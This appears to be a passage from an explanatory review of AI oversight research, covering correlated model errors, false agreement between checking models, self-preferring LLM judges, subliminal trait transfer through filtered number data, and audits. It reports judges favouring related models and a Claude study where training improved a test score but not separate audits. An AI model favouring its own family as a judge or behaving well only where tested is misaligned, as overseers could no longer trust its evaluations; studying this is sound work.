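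Labelling the test with a different model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

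Models from the same company agreed more often, but unrelated models could also agree closely. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

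Wrong answer keys could explain part of the overlap in models' mistakes. If two good models both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, their answers count as a shared mistake. If the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, those questions could make up about an eighth of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 60%, but half of those of a model that scores 90%. Shared mistakes would then seem to increase with accuracy even if the models' real mistakes were unrelated. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, which could lead models to make the same mistakes.

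Kim and colleagues then used one model at a time as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others, much like the teacher-labelled test in the opening example. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

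A fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right. If two models are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing measure that corrects for this:

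similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of the questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the models' probabilities. They used it to compare each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

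Strong students also gained more from weak teachers when the two models had made less similar mistakes before training. Goel and colleagues found this in 12 teacher-student pairs trained on 15 language tasks. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 when they controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

The students averaged 75.1% before training, 82.5% after training on the weak teachers' labels, and 86.3% after training on gold labels. When the gold-trained student got an item wrong and the weak teacher got it right, the student trained by the weak teacher was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that the teachers passed on knowledge that elicitation with gold labels had missed. Some of those right answers may just reflect differences between training runs, but a student is more likely to benefit if its teacher's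 knowledge differs from its own.

### Two models that accept the same false claim

When one model checks another, a mistake that both make raises no alarm. In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often this happens. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their mistakes. The share of false claims that both accept, which they call false agreement, is

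false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap we would expect if the mistakes were unrelated. With error rates of 10% and 5%, it is 0.5%. If the weaker model shares all of the better model's mistakes, false agreement is 5%, ten times as high. It could also fall below 0.5% if each model were less likely to be wrong where the other is wrong. With *ρ* = 0.25, false agreement is about 2.1%, so checking against the weaker model misses roughly two fifths of the better model's mistakes.

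Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. Without training for the task, many models accepted claims too readily, so the researchers adjusted the thresholds before comparing answers. On three of the datasets (inferences from short texts, yes-or-no reading questions and film reviews), the median pair of models had between 8% and 37% false claims among those both accepted. The figure was below 3% on simple factual statements.

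Linear probes trained on gold labels to predict whether a claim is true from a model's activations reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate than the models' answers. The correlation between mistakes was slightly higher for probes (0.28) than for answers (0.25).

A common precaution is to take the second model from a different family. With probes built from the average activations of true and false claims, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With probes fitted by logistic regression, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit is so small because about half of false agreement comes from the *p*₁*p*₂ term in the formula, which depends only on how often each model is wrong. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs,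 so measuring the overlap on a labelled sample is a much better way to choose a checker than going by who made it.

The models in this study gave immediate yes-or-no verdicts on fixed claims. Models that reason before answering, or that check each other's writing, might share more or fewer mistakes.

More judges don't necessarily solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer served as the gold label. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is roughly

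effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between the mistakes of two judges. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, this is 2.2, and no number of similar judges could raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been fewer than one. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the votes better recovered at most 11% of this kind of shortfall, even with access to the gold labels.

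Some of these "mistakes" may be differences in interpretation. People disagreed on many of the items, and the models called too many pairs of sentences contradictory, perhaps because they read them more strictly than most people do. But the panel was also worth only about two votes when choosing the better of two chatbot replies, a task on which it was 93% accurate.

### What contradiction checks can certify

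Contradictions can reveal some shared mistakes without gold labels. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, one statement is that 61 is less than 72 and the other is that 61 is greater than 72, so only one can be true. If two models each accept both statements, they must have accepted the same false claim, even if we don't know which one it is.

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory statements, one true and one false, and both accept the false statement in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true statement. A contradiction check detects these six shared mistakes, so we know the models are both wrong in at least 6% of pairs. In the other four, both models reject the true statement. Their answers are consistent, so no consistency check can distinguish them from correct answers.

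Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher lower limit can be derived from the verdicts alone. The only upper limit is the rate at which the models all accept the same claim, because every claim they all accept could in principle be false. On the three harder datasets, where 8% to 37% of the jointly accepted claims were false, the check certified a lower limit of 2% to 11%.

The check also gets weaker as models become more consistent. A probe trained on both halves of each pair rarely contradicts itself, so the check misses most of its remaining mistakes. A low count of contradictions may therefore mean that the models make few mistakes or that they make them consistently. The guarantee also depends on each pair having exactly one true statement, which could fail if a program negates a claim incorrectly.

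Finding the other shared mistakes requires information from elsewhere. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the activations of both models to rank the claims that both models had accepted by how suspicious they were. A detector that used only the better model's activations worked just as well, and a probe trained to recognise truth worked better. On new datasets, the detector became much less reliable and sometimes ranked true claims as more suspicious than false ones.

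### Preference labels from a language model

For questions with no answer key, such as which of two summaries is better, developers often train a reward model on people's choices. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model makes the choices instead. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI choices using the same training data and the same student design.

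The labeller was Google's PaLM 2 Large and the students were much smaller PaLM 2 models. Models often favour whichever text comes first, so the researchers showed the labeller each pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities. People then rated the finished models without relying on the AI labels. The table shows how often they preferred each trained model to the model before reinforcement learning, and how often they rated its replies harmless.

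| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the original model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the original model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The original model's replies were harmless 64% of the time. When people directly compared the two trained models' summaries and helpful replies, they showed no significant preference for either model.

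This is fairly strong evidence that AI labels can replace ordinary human preference labels, because the final test did not use a model as the judge. It doesn't show that they can replace careful expert judgements. The AI labels were also soft, while the human labels only recorded which summary was preferred, and this difference may explain some of the AI labels' success. Even when the labeller was as small as the student, people preferred the resulting summaries to the original model's 68% of the time.

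In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned whether AI feedback was responsible for the gains in popular open models. Developers usually fine-tuned these models on replies from GPT-3.5, then trained them further on the stronger GPT-4's choices between replies. Sharma and colleagues found that the second stage often raised a model's win rate against an older OpenAI model, as scored by a judge, by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's replies, without preference labels, worked as well or better for every model they tested. When both stages used GPT-4, the second stage added almost nothing. The preference labels seem mainly to have compensated for the weaker teacher in the first stage.

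Their explanation is that preference labels can only reinforce good replies that appear among the choices. If a student's best attempts are worse than GPT-4's usual replies, the student may learn more by imitating GPT-4 than from GPT-4's preferences among the student's attempts.

This does not contradict Lee and colleagues, who compared AI preferences with human preferences and did not test AI-written replies as a third option. The two studies also differ in who judged the results. Sharma and colleagues used the same model, with the same instructions, to choose the preferred replies in training and to score the final students. They expected this to favour the preference-trained students, so it was striking that those students didn't win. However, GPT-4 may also favour the other students, because they learned to write like GPT-4.

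### Judges that favour related models

Li, Sun and colleagues later measured this effect, which they call preference leakage, in a 2025 paper of the same name. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write replies to the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of replies, then used the three large models to judge the students against one another.

The leakage score is the percentage by which the win rate a student gets from its own teacher exceeds the average of the rates from its teacher and the other judge. If the teacher gives its student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50%. The teacher's rate is a fifth higher than that, so the score is 20%. The table gives the average score for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student.

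| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data came from a student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Two judges that each favour their own student can't both be right, but the score doesn't show which one is. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage when compared with each other, so the effect wasn't universal.

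The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' replies, but a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the replies must carry traces of the teacher's style. When another model rewrote the replies to remove stylistic features, the score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on objective questions such as mathematics.

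The leakage score also depended on the training method, and was only 5.2% when the students learned from a model's preferences instead of its replies. This makes Sharma and colleagues' comparison harder to interpret, because GPT-4's bias as a judge may have helped fine-tuning on its replies more than training on its preferences. Human ratings of their models would show how much of the result remains without that bias.

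Bias towards related models is easy to mistake for good judgement. If a Qwen judge often prefers Qwen's replies, but other judges also like them, Qwen may simply write well. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how different judges treated the same model, using 9,312 judgements by four families of models. Judges rated replies from other models in their family, but never their own.

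Qwen's replies won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with judges from other families, an excess of 7.6 points. Replies from Yi, a weaker family, won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others, also an excess of 7.6 points. A simpler measure, which compared a judge's support for its own family with its support for the rest, had made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased. With the corrected measure, judges from all four families favoured their own family's replies, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. For comparison, adjacent models near the top of one popular leaderboard are typically only about one point apart.

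The bias remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human ratings of quality, although the raters often disagreed. Familiarity may explain much of the bias. The judge models gave each token of their own family's replies about twice the probability they gave to other families' tokens, and controlling for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

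Hiding the models' names may not do much to stop judges from favouring their own answers, because it leaves whatever bias comes from the writing itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges in a medical test favoured their own answers with or without names, though slightly less when names were shown. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the clues in the writing by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that they or other models had picked from a shared list. Without names, the judges no longer preferred their own selections. When the researchers attached names, true or false, judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the others.

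### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, the researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers. A student trained on the remaining replies becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although it never saw the instruction about cats.

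A person reading the training data would see only numbers, so developers can't rely on filtering out suspicious text to stop the trait. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved that if the two start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

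Researchers disagree about what produces the effect in practice. Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that some tokens are entangled, so making certain numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues traced the trait to the few places where teacher and student would predict different tokens, and the effect vanished when they left those tokens out of training.

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the training method is responsible. LoRA trains only an adapter, which changes a matrix of parameters *W* to

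*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, *α* sets the size of the change, and the rank *r* limits how complex the change can be. With Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both weakened at higher and lower ranks, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters directly.

The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the opening instruction that states what the model is. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. The rate was 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with the usual one, which identifies the model as Qwen. Before training, it was 8.9%.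 In students trained with the usual prompt, switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

These experiments show that the effect is fragile in the small open models tested, but calling it an artifact may go too far. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them. Their proof doesn't assume an adapter, though it covers only a single tiny training step and doesn't predict how strong a trait will become. Both sides could be partly right if shared starting parameters make the transfer possible and the training settings determine whether it is large enough to notice.

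A student can seem free of a trait under one prompt and show it in nearly every answer under another, so a safety test that always uses the same prompt could miss the trait.

### Independent audits

An audit can catch shared mistakes if its evidence comes from outside the process that trained the student. It doesn't always need a full set of gold labels. In the opening example, the exact copy and the better student disagree on 130 of the 1,000 test items. If people carefully label only those 130 and find that the better student is right on 100 and the copy on 30, that is enough to show that the better student leads by 7 percentage points on the full test.

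The 870 items on which they agree could still contain shared mistakes. These don't affect the difference between the students, but they do affect how good either one is. If people check a random 200 of these items and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of the agreed answers are wrong. They should label the items before seeing the models' answers, or they may repeat the mistakes they are looking for.

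Model judges can reduce the number of gold labels an audit needs, but the reduction is limited. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce that number by more than half. Li and colleagues reduced one measure of a judge's bias from 17.8 to 7.3 by calibrating the judge on a separate set of examples. Prompting the judge to avoid bias didn't help.

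An audit also has to cover situations unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in a test built on fictional dilemmas. The most direct method, training on cases like those in the test, improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

Less direct training worked better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

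The problem here was that the direct training and the test used the same kind of situation, not that a label was wrong. A model could therefore do better on both by learning how to behave in that situation alone. Without the separate audits, the researchers could not have told this apart from a broader change in behaviour.
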